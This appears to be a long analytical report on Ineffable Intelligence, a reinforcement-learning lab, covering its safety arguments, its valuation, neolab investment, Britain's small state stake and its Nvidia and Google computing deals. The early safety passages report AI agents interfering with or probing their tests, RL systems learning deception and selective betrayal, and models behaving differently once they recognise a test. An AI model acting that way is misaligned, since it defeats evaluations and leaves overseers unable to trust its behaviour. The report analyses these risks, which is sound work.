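Silver's side sees this freedom as a strength, and Huang and Lin promote the prospect of "non-human strategies for reasoning". Byrnes points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a safety method called MONA, treat effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger. The same ability can be both a strength and a danger, because experts can't easily check a plan that none of them would have thought of.

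AlphaProof's proofs were quite unlike human ones, but this matters less in mathematics because a proof checker can still confirm them. No such checker exists for a plan to run a company or a power grid, and people need to know what the plan would do besides achieve its goal.

Human text also gives a model a rough sense of how people expect one another to behave. Pre-training turns what people write directly into what the model does, so if polite answers usually follow questions in the text, the model tends to answer politely without being rewarded for it. Byrnes therefore considers the apparent niceness of today's LLMs some evidence that they really are fairly safe.

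An RL system can learn the same norms merely as facts about how people behave. Byrnes gives the example of a system that watches a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue if it can get ice cream faster by pushing in. Showing superlearners human behaviour later on wouldn't necessarily make them care about human norms, and neither would teaching them to collaborate in a simulation. If cooperation brings more reward in 95% of situations, an agent can learn to cooperate in those and still betray its partners in the other 5%.

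Imitating people has its own dangers. Human writing contains the mistaken ideas that worry Silver and Sutton, as well as many lies, threats and attempts at manipulation. A model that has learned to predict this writing can reproduce all of these, whereas a superlearner would start without them.

A system trained only on rewards could still discover deception for itself. Silver and Sutton's list of reinforcement learning successes includes poker and Stratego, two games in which bluffing helps players win, and self-play took programs to human level or beyond in both. Leaving out human text removes examples of both deception and honesty, but the incentive to deceive remains, so on safety alone it looks like a bad choice.

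The evidence from existing models is inconclusive. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs were showing small but growing amounts of ruthless behaviour as developers trained them with more RL. In 2026, developers and outside testers reported agents that tried to find out how tests would score them, or interfered with the tests. Those agents had all been pre-trained on human text, so such pre-training doesn't prevent reward-seeking. It could even have contributed, since people also cheat on tests.

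When models recognise a test, it is also harder to find out how they would behave elsewhere. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher and early developer of Lean argues that future experiments will therefore reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human control. A superlearner might be easier to test in this respect. Unlike LLMs, which have read about AI laboratories and safety tests, a system that has only experienced a simulation has little reason to suspect that anyone is watching. This advantage would end once Ineffable connected the system to the real world, where it might not behave as well as it did in the simulation.

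### What Ineffable has made public

By early December 2026, Ineffable did not seem to have published a safety framework, in which an AI company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. It had not announced any outside testing or published a charter putting safety ahead of profit. Ineffable may have little to test yet, but a company whose stated aim is superintelligence could already say what test results would make it stop.

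Little is known about who could overrule Silver. With George Rose gone from the board, Silver is the only director Kahn names. Investors may have undisclosed board seats or vetoes, some perhaps resulting from the questions Index asked. Under British company law, whoever holds more than half the votes can normally appoint and remove directors. If Silver still owns 59% to 78% of the company, as the register suggests, he probably has that power unless he has signed some of it away. The state is also a shareholder, but Sovereign AI (2026) describes its role as providing capital and practical help, including access to supercomputers.

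None of the six "cofounders" has a publicly described role in safety. Oh leads reinforcement learning, Wojciech Czarnecki leads the science team, and Alexandre Laterre leads research engineering. Lasse Espeholt is in charge of computing and engineering strategy, Chris Apps leads "mission acceleration", and Heather Gorham works on computing, fundraising and operations. Safety may be part of several of these jobs, or someone less senior may be responsible for it. Ineffable declined to tell Kahn more about the hires.

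The clearest public commitment is Silver's promise to donate his gains from Ineffable through Founders Pledge. Frank Chang of Flying Fish told GeekWire that the promise showed how committed Silver is to the mission. It weakens one motive for cutting corners, because he won't get richer by rushing. But he may still want to prove a theory he has spent his career on or to beat his rivals, and a higher share price would mean a larger gift. His investors have made no such promise and expect a return. The pledge also gives the charities no say in how Ineffable trains or tests its systems.

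## Whether a lab without a product can be worth $5.1bn

Silver has promised his gains to charity, but his investors want a profit. The company had no sales to base a valuation on, so they had to judge what a small chance of an enormous success was worth.

### The odds behind the price

Frank Chang of Flying Fish, one of the investors, told GeekWire he believes that LLMs can't reach superintelligence, and that if Ineffable far surpasses them, the returns will be "well worth it" even at a valuation of more than $5bn. He also expects Silver's record and character to attract the best researchers. Index Ventures made a similar "people bet" on Silver.

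Chang's argument starts with an "if", and almost any ambitious company would be worth its price if its plan worked. The harder question is how likely success has to be. Suppose it means a company worth $1tn, the value that Anthropic had reached by April on secondary markets, where existing shareholders sell to new ones. Suppose also that later rounds halve the seed investors' stake, which is roughly what happens if the company sells a fifth of itself three more times (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). At the post-money valuation of $5.1bn, each dollar invested would return:

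payoff = ½ × $1,000bn ÷ $5.1bn ≈ 98 dollars

If failure returns nothing, investors break even on average when the chance of success is 1 in 98, or about 1%, and triple their money when it is about 3%.

| Value if Ineffable succeeds | Payoff per dollar | Chance needed to break even | Chance needed to triple the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2tn | $196 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| $1tn | $98 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| $150bn | $14.7 | 6.8% | 20.4% |
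| $100bn | $9.8 | 10.2% | 30.6% |

Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic was heading for a stock market value of up to $2tn, while one research firm put it at $150bn. If people can disagree that much about a company with large revenues, nobody can know what a successful Ineffable would be worth.

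According to *The Neolab Wild West* (Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues, 2026), the most highly valued tenth of software companies trade at about 15 to 18 times the next year's revenue. At those multiples, a $1tn company would need annual revenue of $56bn to $67bn, and a $100bn company would need about $6bn. The article comes from NEA, a venture firm that invests in specialised AI labs and so has a reason to be sceptical of general ones.

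A 1% to 3% chance of a $1tn success doesn't seem absurd for the person who led AlphaZero. A 30% chance would be very hard to defend, because nobody has shown that a system can learn to do science from scratch. The price therefore makes sense mainly to someone who expects success to be worth far more than $100bn. But an investor could assign a 3% chance to almost any famous researcher's plan, and it might take years to show that the number was too high.

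### What the simple odds leave out

The long wait for a return makes the bet worse. Joshi and colleagues expect investors in research-led labs to wait five to seven years for any commercial signal, and a sale or stock market listing could take longer. Tripling the money over ten years is a return of only 11.6% a year. An investor who wants 20% a year for ten years must get back $6.20 for every dollar invested, which raises the required chance to 6.3% for a $1tn company and 63% for a $100bn one.

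Ineffable might also need more money than three further rounds would bring in. If it sold a fifth of itself in each of six rounds, the seed investors would keep only 26% of their original stake. Their payoff from a $1tn company would fall to about $51 per dollar invested, and the chance of success they need to break even would rise to almost 2%.

Leonis Capital, a small San Francisco venture firm, uses a similar calculation to show how much the entry price matters. 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese version of the firm's report, compares two imaginary investments in labs that both end up worth $100bn. A superintelligence lab priced at $32bn that still has to raise $15bn returns about 2.5 times the investment, while a lab priced at $1bn that needs only another $300m returns about 87 times. At the same final value, Ineffable would return 9.8 times the investment if its investors' stake halved,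 or 15.7 times if they lost only a fifth of their stake, as Leonis's figures imply for the more expensive lab.

Investors may also recover some of their money if Ineffable fails. Leonis points to Inflection, Adept and Character, AI startups whose teams remained valuable to larger companies even when the business couldn't continue on its own. If investors recovered half their money in a failure, and a success were worth $100bn, the chance of success they need to break even would fall from 10.2% to 5.4%, but the chance they need to triple their money would fall only from 30.6% to 26.9%.

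Radical Ventures, a venture firm with stakes in many AI labs, warns that some deals to hire a lab's staff pay investors little or nothing. It adds that there are few natural buyers, because most of the large cloud companies already have a partner lab. Any right to be repaid before other shareholders would help investors only if a buyer paid for the company as well as hiring its staff.

Seed investors can profit from a long shot without waiting for the research to succeed. If Ineffable makes some progress, or just stays popular with investors, a later investor may buy shares at a higher price. The seed investors can then report a gain and sometimes sell part of their stake. Whoever buys that part takes on the risk that the research will fail.

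### How other neolabs have fared

Some early investors in neolabs have gained a lot in this way, at least on paper. Mirendil, a San Francisco lab that builds AI agents to do AI research, launched in June 2026 with a $200m seed round at a valuation of about $1bn. It raised another $1bn in November, Rojas (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*. The company gave no valuation for that round, but reports in September had put it at $5bn. If the round closed at that valuation and both figures were post-money, the seed investors' shares roughly quadrupled in value in five months.

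In October Mirendil said that one researcher, working with AI agents, had pre-trained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10m in computing. It has not disclosed any revenue, so the new investors were still paying mostly for a research result.

Flapping Airplanes, also in San Francisco, had less to show. The Next Web's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026) reports that it raised $1bn in October, at four times its January valuation, with no product on sale. If the $6bn includes the new money, its seed investors' shares rose about 3.3-fold in nine months. Index Ventures co-led the October round and Sequoia took part, so two of Ineffable's backers paid well above the January price for another lab at the research stage.

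Thinking Machines shows that later buyers don't always appear. In late 2025 it tried to raise money at a $50bn valuation, about four times its previous $12bn, but according to Leonis the round never closed. The company did release a product in October 2025: Tinker, a service for customising open language models. Within about three months, at least three of its cofounders had left for Meta or OpenAI. Such departures are a serious risk for investors who paid for the people.

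The best sale so far was of a specialist, Prior Labs, which makes AI models for data in tables. The German software company SAP bought it in May 2026 and committed more than €1bn to it, according to Joshi and colleagues. That is close to the amount Ineffable raised, but Prior Labs had a working model that SAP could use, so the sale is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for Ineffable before its research works.

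AMI Labs and Recursive Superintelligence do not seem to have raised more money since the spring, which is not surprising within a year of a large round. Labs can fall behind without running out of money. Radical Ventures cites Magic and Poolside, two coding startups that it thinks OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code have overtaken.

Few neolabs have sales that an outsider could use to judge them. Leonis found that only 16 of the 119 in its data had disclosed any revenue. One of them, the French company Mistral, had annual recurring revenue of about $400m and a valuation of $14bn, or 35 times its revenue. Another, the robotics lab Skild, had revenue of $30m and the same valuation, or 467 times its revenue.

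### How many neolabs are really an alternative to language models

Neolabs tend to present themselves as a break with established AI companies, and people sometimes call them "non-LLM" labs. The label fits Ineffable, but many others still rely on language models.

Estimates of the total investment depend on what counts as a neolab. Leonis counts $94.3bn invested since 2024 in 119 labs, including makers of robots and drugs. Radical Ventures counts more than $40bn invested in more than 40 labs over three years. Ineffable's $1.1bn is 1.2% of Leonis's total. Neither firm gives a full breakdown by method, but the known funding rounds of some prominent labs allow a partial comparison.

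| Approach | Lab | Money raised | Relation to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without human data | Ineffable | $1.1bn | Leaves them out |
| World models | AMI Labs | $1.03bn | Predicts environments instead of text |
| World models | Emulate | Up to $700m, in talks | Predicts environments instead of text |
| Customising models | Thinking Machines | $2bn | Builds on them |
| Automating AI research | Mirendil | $1.2bn | Uses rivals' models and its own |
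| Automating AI research | Recursive Superintelligence | €555m | Probably builds on them |
| Improving AI systems at work | Noeri | $110m | Combines and adapts them |
| Training with less data and computing | Flapping Airplanes | $1.18bn | Unclear |

Mirendil is the clearest case of a neolab that depends on the companies it hopes to rival. Its platform, Lor, runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models alongside open-source ones and its own. Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, doesn't try to replace existing models either. Its system adjusts a customer's instructions and tools, and chooses which model should do each step (Dina, 2026, *Stanford professors’ AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*). Recursive Superintelligence wants AI to improve its own design. That probably involves language models too, since today's research agents run on them.

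The label fits world-model labs better. But they usually train on video and sensor data, much of which people recorded, so they have not given up human data in the way Ineffable plans to.

Radical Ventures sorts the labs into six technical approaches, but the boundaries between them are blurred. It puts Ineffable under reinforcement learning with Reflection, which is going to supply AI models to America's national laboratories. It puts Inception Labs under diffusion, which produces a whole block of text at once and then refines it, but is still a kind of language modelling. It lists Flapping Airplanes under energy-based models, which score complete solutions against a set of constraints, though the company's founders told Bloomberg that their work was training AI with less data and getting more out of each chip.

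Ineffable's research should succeed or fail for different reasons than most AI research. If language models stop improving, Mirendil and Noeri will suffer along with OpenAI, while Ineffable's approach will look more valuable. Radical counts Sequoia and Lightspeed among the most active investors in AI model companies, so a stake in Ineffable partly insures them against their other investments failing. They could reasonably pay a little more for it than its odds of success alone would justify.

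The insurance is flawed, though, because a disappointment with language models would probably lower the price of every AI company for a while. Unless Ineffable had strong results by then, it would have to raise money when investors were least willing to provide it.

Even if Chang is right that LLMs will eventually reach a limit, the autumn's mathematical proofs show that Ineffable now has to surpass much stronger systems to earn the returns he described.

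### Whether neolab prices are a bubble

A bubble forms when buyers pay mainly because they expect someone else to pay more later. Critics accused AI investors of doing this before Ineffable existed. In 2025 The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* called it "vibe valuing", and its main example was Thinking Machines, which had raised $2bn before it had much of a strategy.

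Leonis has since explained how this can happen without anyone being foolish. Biotech companies also spend years on research before they sell anything, but clinical trials give their investors a series of public tests, and the price can rise or fall after each one. Neolabs have no such tests. Their milestones differ from lab to lab and are mostly secret, so investors look at who has joined, how much computing power the lab has secured and how fast its valuation is rising. The last measure is circular, because investors treat a rising valuation as a reason to pay more.

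The investors' best reply is that qualified researchers are scarce. Leonis itself estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide could credibly lead the training of a near-frontier model. Large AI companies offer some of them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay. A startup can compete only with shares, and a high valuation makes those shares look more valuable. At Ineffable's April valuation, for example, a researcher who received 0.5% of the company would hold shares worth $25.5m on paper.

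A high price can therefore help a lab succeed, but that doesn't make it right. If the next investors refuse to pay it, the researcher's $25.5m stake will lose value along with everyone else's, and the best people may leave. Leonis has its own interests here. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025), it raised a $25m fund that year, far too little to lead rounds like Ineffable's, and its first fund backed startups that use AI in their products. Still, its comparison with biotech is convincing, and Ineffable has yet to publish anything that could serve as such a test.

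Some critics think the headline numbers are misleading. TechCrunch describes rounds in which the lead investor buys some shares at a low price and others at a higher one, and the startup then announces the valuation based on the higher price. Wesley Chan of FPV Ventures told the site that this was a symptom of bubble-like behaviour and that "only airlines can get away with" selling one product at two prices. Gizmodo makes a related point, joking that a lemonade stand is worth a quadrillion dollars if someone pays $1 for a small enough piece of it.

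Ineffable's valuation is better supported than the lemonade stand's, because investors paid $1.1bn in cash for more than a fifth of the company. There are no reports that they paid two different prices in April, but the full terms are private.

Another worry is that so much money has gone to so few companies. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised $240bn by June, 68% of American venture funding that year. Joshi and colleagues put the total private value of AI research labs at about $1.68tn, with 93.6% of it in general-purpose labs and nearly all of that in four companies. Early rounds are becoming concentrated too. In January, Fortune reported a Crunchbase estimate that more than 40% of seed and Series A money in 2026 had gone into rounds of at least $100m.

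Most of this concentration has little to do with Ineffable, whose round equals only about 0.3% of American venture funding in those months. OpenAI and Anthropic have tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue between them, which their investors can use to judge them.

But Ineffable's investors do depend on what the leading companies turn out to be worth, since the idea of a $1tn success comes from them. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, argues that cheap Chinese models have forced price wars, and that misbehaving agents and a copyright ruling have exposed AI companies to large legal claims. Marcus has long doubted LLMs, but his points about prices and liability don't depend on that doubt and would also apply to a superlearner. A machine could make great discoveries and still earn modest profits if competitors soon offered something similar.

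The neolabs also share many of the same investors. Leonis found Nvidia among the shareholders of 34 of its 119 labs, more than any venture firm. Shared investors make spreading money over many companies less protective than usual. If 100 independent bets each have a 1% chance of paying off, the chance that at least one does is 63%. But if all 100 labs depend on the same few investors to keep paying for computing, most of them could fail at once if those investors lose confidence, including some whose research was going well.

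Sceptics also doubt that a lab with no customers will notice its mistakes soon enough. Customers leave when a product disappoints them, but a well-funded lab can pursue a poor idea for years. One reply is that early customers can also push a research company towards small improvements that sell at once. Leonis adds that a breakthrough in a general AI model can reach paying customers within months, so a company could still grow quickly after a long period without revenue. Both replies depend on the research working, and investors would want some way to check that before the money runs out.

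If the $94.3bn invested in all the neolabs bought an average stake of about a fifth, and later rounds halve that to a tenth, the labs would need to be worth about $2.8tn in total for those investors to triple their money. That is nearly three times the $1tn success that Chang's argument requires. It could happen if AI transforms the economy, but railways also transformed the economy and, as Leonis notes, repeatedly ruined their investors.

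Leonis expects different kinds of investor to back different kinds of neolab, rather than all the neolabs collapsing together. It expects venture funds to move towards labs that can test their ideas cheaply and sell the results quickly. Only 8% of the money in its data has gone to such labs, while about 60% has gone to slow, expensive research such as superintelligence and humanoid robots. Leonis thinks this slower research suits governments better, because they can value a new capability even when it earns them little.

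## What the British state bought and what it can expect

Even if such slow research suits governments, the British state bought only a small stake in Ineffable, probably less than 1%, through two public bodies. It has disclosed no terms that would oblige the company to stay in Britain.

### The two public investors

The British Business Bank opened in 2014 to help smaller businesses get finance. It typically invests through private funds, which choose the companies, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. It also buys shares directly. When it announced the Ineffable deal, the bank reported nine AI investments in the previous 12 months, including one in the driverless-car company Wayve.

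The bank invested its $20m through its commercial subsidiary, British Patient Capital. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* (2026) gives the amount as £14.8m. George Mills, an investment director at the bank, said it wanted to help strategically important businesses "scale and stay in the UK". The bank added in the small print that the deal implied no government endorsement of Ineffable, although two ministers praised the company on the same day.

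The Sovereign AI Fund launched with a budget of £500m on 16 April 2026, 11 days before Ineffable announced its round. It picks companies itself, and its first chair was James Wise, a partner at the venture firm Balderton. A government-owned company, British Technology Investments, buys shares on the fund's behalf. Asked in a parliamentary question who approves these purchases and what role ministers play, the AI minister wrote that an independent committee takes the vast majority of decisions and that the company's board may take exceptional ones. He mentioned no role for ministers (Narayan, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund*).

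The fund typically invests £1m to £10m, though Wise put the range at £5m to £10m in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). The amount it invested in Ineffable is confidential. The law firm Ashurst advised both public investors on the deal, so they may well have negotiated their terms together.

### How much of the company the state owns

Dividing each investment by the post-money valuation of $5.1bn gives the stake. The table converts pounds at UKTN's rate of about $1.35.

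| Investor | Amount | Share of the round | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | $20m | 1.8% | 0.39% |
| Sovereign AI Fund, if it invested £1m | $1.4m | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Sovereign AI Fund, if it invested £10m | $13.5m | 1.2% | 0.26% |
| Both, if the fund invested £10m | $33.5m | 3.0% | 0.66% |

The fund could have invested above its usual range in a company this unusual. Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, the fund's home page, gives the upper limit as £10m in one place and £20m in another. Even £20m would have bought only 0.53% of the company, bringing the combined public stake to 0.92%.

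If Ineffable became worth $1tn and later rounds halved the early investors' stakes, as in the earlier example, each dollar would return about $98. The bank's $20m would become almost $2bn. Including the return on £10m from the fund, the state would receive about $3.3bn, which is less than the British government spends in a day.

Britain could gain far more from Ineffable doing its work and paying its taxes in the country than from the state's shares. A company of that size might make $15bn a year in profit. If all of it were taxable in Britain at the standard 25%, the government would collect $3.75bn a year.

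### What the stake can secure

A stake this small gives the state almost no control, and its votes are unlikely to decide anything, especially if Silver still owns most of the company. Under British company law, shareholders with 5% of the votes can make the directors call a general meeting, and those with more than 25% can block a change to the company's constitution. At the April price, 5% would have cost $255m (about £189m), more than a third of the fund's original budget.

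Small investors can negotiate extra rights by contract, but neither public investor has disclosed a board seat, a veto or a right to buy more shares later. Neither has announced that British researchers or safety testers will get early access to what Ineffable builds.

They have disclosed no condition on staying in Britain either, and the fund probably didn't ask for one. Tom Darling's organisation, The New Contract, sent the government freedom of information requests about the fund. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling writes that the answers showed no conditions attached to the investments. Travers Smith also says that the fund doesn't require companies to remain in the UK, though Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* says that other national funds often seek commitments to keep research at home. The bank's terms are less clear, because Darling's requests concerned only the fund.

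The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block a takeover on security grounds whether or not the state owns any shares, so Darling goes too far in concluding that the state is helpless if a technology giant buys one of these companies. He is right, though, about a company moving abroad. Ineffable could open a larger laboratory in California and let the London one shrink, and a shareholder with 0.66% could object but not stop it.

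A research contract might have secured more for the government. In May it was planning contracts for AI startups worth up to £5m each and £96m in total. The companies would own what they invented, but the government would expect to keep the right to use it, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026). The Ineffable investment cost at least three times as much as one of these contracts, but no such right has been made public.

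### Computing time, visas and government contracts

The fund promotes itself mainly as offering things private investors can't. One is time on Britain's public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. Each company can get up to a million GPU hours, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). A GPU hour is one hour of running a GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models.

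A million chip-hours would keep 5,000 chips busy for just over eight days. AlphaZero's training games were generated on the same number of chips, though today's are much faster. At an assumed commercial price of $2 to $3 an hour, the allocation would be worth $2m to $3m. That would help Ineffable, which raised $1.1bn and has a commercial cloud contract, far less than it would help a startup with $5m in the bank.

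Sovereign AI wrote in August that Ineffable is among the startups it supports with supercomputer access and visas, but it didn't say how much computing time the company gets. Any hours Ineffable uses are unavailable to others. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) puts the public network at more than 5,500 GPUs, and 5,500 running day and night would provide about 48 million GPU-hours a year. By June, startups had applied for more than 67 million, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The fund responded by doubling the amount available to the companies it supports. The government also plans to expand the network twentyfold by 2030.

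The visas probably help Ineffable more. The fund pays the visa fees for each company's first ten research hires from abroad, and the government decides their applications within one working day. Ineffable can easily afford the fees, but it couldn't otherwise buy a decision that fast. It is competing for a few thousand researchers worldwide, and a quick and certain answer could settle whether someone comes to London.

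The fund also promises to help startups win the government as an early customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) launched this part of the offer on 31 August. This help is of little use to Ineffable until the company has something to sell.

### The case for investing

Ministers want Britain to own part of important AI companies and to keep them in the country. In March, before the fund launched, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that buying shares would give Britain a stake in the technologies shaping its future and protect people from economic shocks. A windfall from Ineffable would not protect many people, because it would amount to less than a day's public spending.

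The argument about location is better. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) names DeepMind and the chip designer Arm as British successes, but says companies have too often had to raise money abroad. Joséphine Kant, then the fund's head of ventures, said in the UK government's announcement of the Ineffable deal that ambitious founders should "never have to choose" between their company and their home.

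DeepMind's history offers only limited support for the fund's investment. Google bought the company in 2014, reportedly for about £400m. If the state had owned 0.66%, it would have received about £2.6m and could not have stopped the sale. The laboratory stayed in London anyway and trained many of the people who now work at Ineffable, so Britain kept the researchers without owning a share. Most of the financial gain went to Google, and a public stake would have needed to be many times larger to change that.

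Ministers also hope that an investment will influence people outside the company. Other founders may stay in Britain if they see the state backing someone as prominent as Silver, and private investors may take public support as a sign of quality. The effect on founders is plausible but hard to measure. The fund received more than 200 applications for free computing time in about three months, but that demand isn't evidence that the Ineffable deal attracted the applicants.

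### Whether it would have happened anyway

The state's investment in Ineffable looks weak on additionality, the economists' term for what would not have happened without public money.

In UKTN's *UK's Sovereign AI fund is needed to avoid Trump-era mayhem* (2026), Gregory Mostyn, who runs the startup Wexler, said he thought Britain already had enough early-stage money, but that its companies had to go to American investors for very large rounds. Travers Smith also places the shortage at the growth stage. Both were discussing the fund as a whole, but Ineffable fits their description closely because it needed a very large round and found two American firms to lead it.

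Investors were already competing to join a round of about $1bn two months before the fund launched. If the fund put in £10m, the round would have been about $1.07bn without any public money. That is still more than AMI Labs raised, so Ineffable would have set the European record anyway.

The fund could reply that it invests on commercial terms, so the money was not a subsidy. If the shares were worth what everyone paid for them, taxpayers lost nothing by buying some, whether or not Silver needed the cash. This is a fair defence against the charge of waste, but it means the state was just another investor in a very risky company, when the same money could have changed more elsewhere. The $33.5m would have paid for the whole seed round of roughly seven to 13 ordinary startups, at LaunchRock's typical round size of $2.5m to $5m.

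Wise says the fund's cheques, which some people call too small, can change the course of a company. That is surely true for an ordinary startup, but even a £10m cheque would have been only about 1% of Ineffable's round.

The government's measures of success may not reveal the problem. In another written answer, Narayan said that it would judge the fund partly by how much private capital it mobilises. Sovereign AI points to an earlier scheme in which £100m of public grants "leveraged" more than £1.25bn of later private investment, or £12.50 for every public pound. If the fund invested £10m in Ineffable, the round would have about $32 of private money for every public dollar. That would count as a great success on the same measure, even though nearly all of the private money was coming anyway.

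A fairer test would compare companies the fund supports with similar ones it narrowly turns down. The fund has received more than 200 applications for computing time, enough to try this at least for that part of its offer. According to correspondence published by the UK Parliament, the department was to give MPs more detail on subjects including the measurement of private investment linked to public AI spending.

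The fund's supporters have a stronger reply on location, because the risk of losing a company grows as it succeeds. The law firm CMS doubts that founders who take British support will stay for good, since the London Stock Exchange has been losing listings to the United States. In the House of Lords on 1 June, a peer asked how the government would keep companies in Britain once they were ready to grow. The minister pointed to public computing, procurement and special zones for AI infrastructure but mentioned no binding commitment, according to Westminster Brief's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a transcript of the debate. Someone who has known Silver since the seed round may at least hear early that he is thinking of moving, and can then offer him an incentive to stay.

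Critics such as Darling would prefer a written promise. Travers Smith prefers incentives, because forcing companies to stay rarely produces the best companies. The state may not have been able to get a written promise from Ineffable, since Silver had more willing investors than he needed and could have refused a condition that his other backers didn't impose. A small company that depends on the fund's money or computing time would find it much harder to refuse.

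The fund seems to have used that bargaining power with some startups. By late April, it had offered supercomputer time to six: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. In return, some of them gave it a right of first refusal on future investments. That right could be valuable if one of those companies does well, and it is more than the state is known to have obtained from Ineffable.

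### The state as a picker of companies

Choosing individual companies exposes the government to mistakes it can avoid when the British Business Bank spreads money through private funds. It also raises the question of who chooses the companies.

The fund first bought shares in Callosum, which makes software for running AI across different kinds of chips, and then in Ineffable. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, followed in May. By early December, the fund had invested in at least eight companies, including CuspAI and Olix.

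Three of the eight deals came in November. The fund gave money and computing time to Potential Sciences, a chemistry startup that wants to improve how AI designs medicines, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). It then joined the British Business Bank again to invest in Fractile, a chip designer based in London and Bristol. It also invested in the defence company Agon, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026).

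Fractile's deal looks a lot like Ineffable's. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts the round at more than £500m and the company's value at over £5bn. Lightspeed invested in both companies. If the fund put £10m into Fractile, it bought less than 0.2% of the company. The fund says it usually invests early, where its money can have an outsized effect, but in both deals it bought a very small stake in a company that private investors already valued in the billions.

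Darling objects to some of the fund's other investments. His organisation found that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed by the summer were American-owned. Ineffable is probably not one of them, because Silver seems to have kept most of its shares.

Another criticism is that Suzanne Ashman, who became the fund's managing partner in May, stands to profit personally from three companies in its portfolio. Williamson (2026) reports this in *Revealed*, an article based on documents that the government sent to a journalist by mistake. Two of the companies are CuspAI and Olix. Ashman's former employer invested in both, and she is still entitled to part of the profits from some of its funds. She invested in the third company herself.

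The leaked papers include Narayan's conflict-of-interest statement, so she had declared financial interests to the department. Williamson reports no evidence that she improperly influenced a decision. Narayan told Parliament in May that she had got the job through a five-stage competitive process.

The problem would be hard to avoid with anyone qualified for the post, because experienced venture investors have usually already invested in some of the companies the government might choose. The government can ask them to sell those interests or stay out of decisions that affect them, and publishing their declarations would let outsiders check. Ashman arrived after the fund had invested in Ineffable, but she will be in charge if it has to decide whether to invest again.

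## What the money is being spent on and who supplies it

Ineffable has not published a budget. Its announcements since the round have been about computing power and senior staff. Computing will probably cost more than staff, because a system that learns from its own experience needs computing time to produce that experience.

### Why experience is expensive

Pre-training a language model starts with text that already exists, but a reinforcement learning system has to generate its training data first, which can take far more computing than learning from it. To choose a single move during training, AlphaZero evaluated about 800 positions with its network. Learning from the result took roughly as much computing as three more evaluations. More than 99% of the computing therefore went into generating the example, and the total was about 270 times what it would have taken to learn from an example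 that someone else had supplied. Silver's team therefore used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network.

The data also quickly becomes less useful. A developer can train one model after another on the same library of text, but a strong player learns little from a weak player's games, so the system has to keep producing new ones. Simulating chess takes almost no computing, but a simulated world detailed enough to teach engineering would need a lot of computing of its own.

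When Nvidia announced its project with Ineffable in May, it contrasted reinforcement learning (RL) with pre-training, in which a fixed dataset flows through the system. An RL system has to act, observe, score and update in tight loops. That places greater demands on the connections between chips, the speed of their memory and the machines that run the current version of the network.

Suppose the network's policy improves once a second, but each new version takes ten seconds to reach the machines running the simulations. Those machines will always use a policy that is ten versions old, so the experience they send back will be partly out of date. Programmers can correct for this by giving less weight to actions that the current policy would be unlikely to choose, but a faster connection wastes less of the experience.

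Silver made a similar point in October, when Google and Nvidia announced that more customers would get the machines Ineffable was using. According to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google Cloud та NVIDIA оголосили про загальну доступність інфраструктури* (2026), he said that superlearners need very fast links between creating experience and training on it, and singled out the link between the machines' general-purpose processors and their GPUs. Simulations often run on the general-purpose processors and neural networks on the GPUs.

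### The agreements with Nvidia and Google

In the Nvidia project, engineers from both companies are working out how to build a system for large-scale RL training. They started on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's established generation of AI hardware, and planned to move to its successor, Vera Rubin. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how many engineers or chips are involved, how long the project will last, or whether either company is paying the other. It says it wants to learn what hardware and software this kind of training will require, so it could benefit even if the superlearner fails.

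The Google agreement followed on 16 June. Google Cloud became Ineffable's "preferred cloud partner", and Ineffable said it would deploy one of the largest clusters of A5X, Google's name for its Vera Rubin machines. Each rack holds 72 GPUs. The announcement on PR Newswire does not give the number of chips, the price, the duration or the location.

In *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, Adshead (2026) calls Google the exclusive partner, but Google's status as a "preferred" partner leaves Ineffable free to rent from others. Kahn dates the announcement to July, perhaps because the first machines came into use then.

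On 21 July Nvidia announced that Google's first A5X machines were running for Ineffable. Lasse Espeholt, who leads Ineffable's computing strategy, said the company was "already testing infra for our superlearners". Testing infrastructure means checking that the equipment works, so this isn't evidence that Ineffable had begun training a superlearner.

Nvidia advertises that its new machines produce ten times as much output per megawatt as Grace Blackwell. The figure comes from the cloud company CoreWeave, which measured how fast the machines ran DeepSeek-R1, a language model. Ineffable's gain could be quite different, especially if much of its work is simulation.

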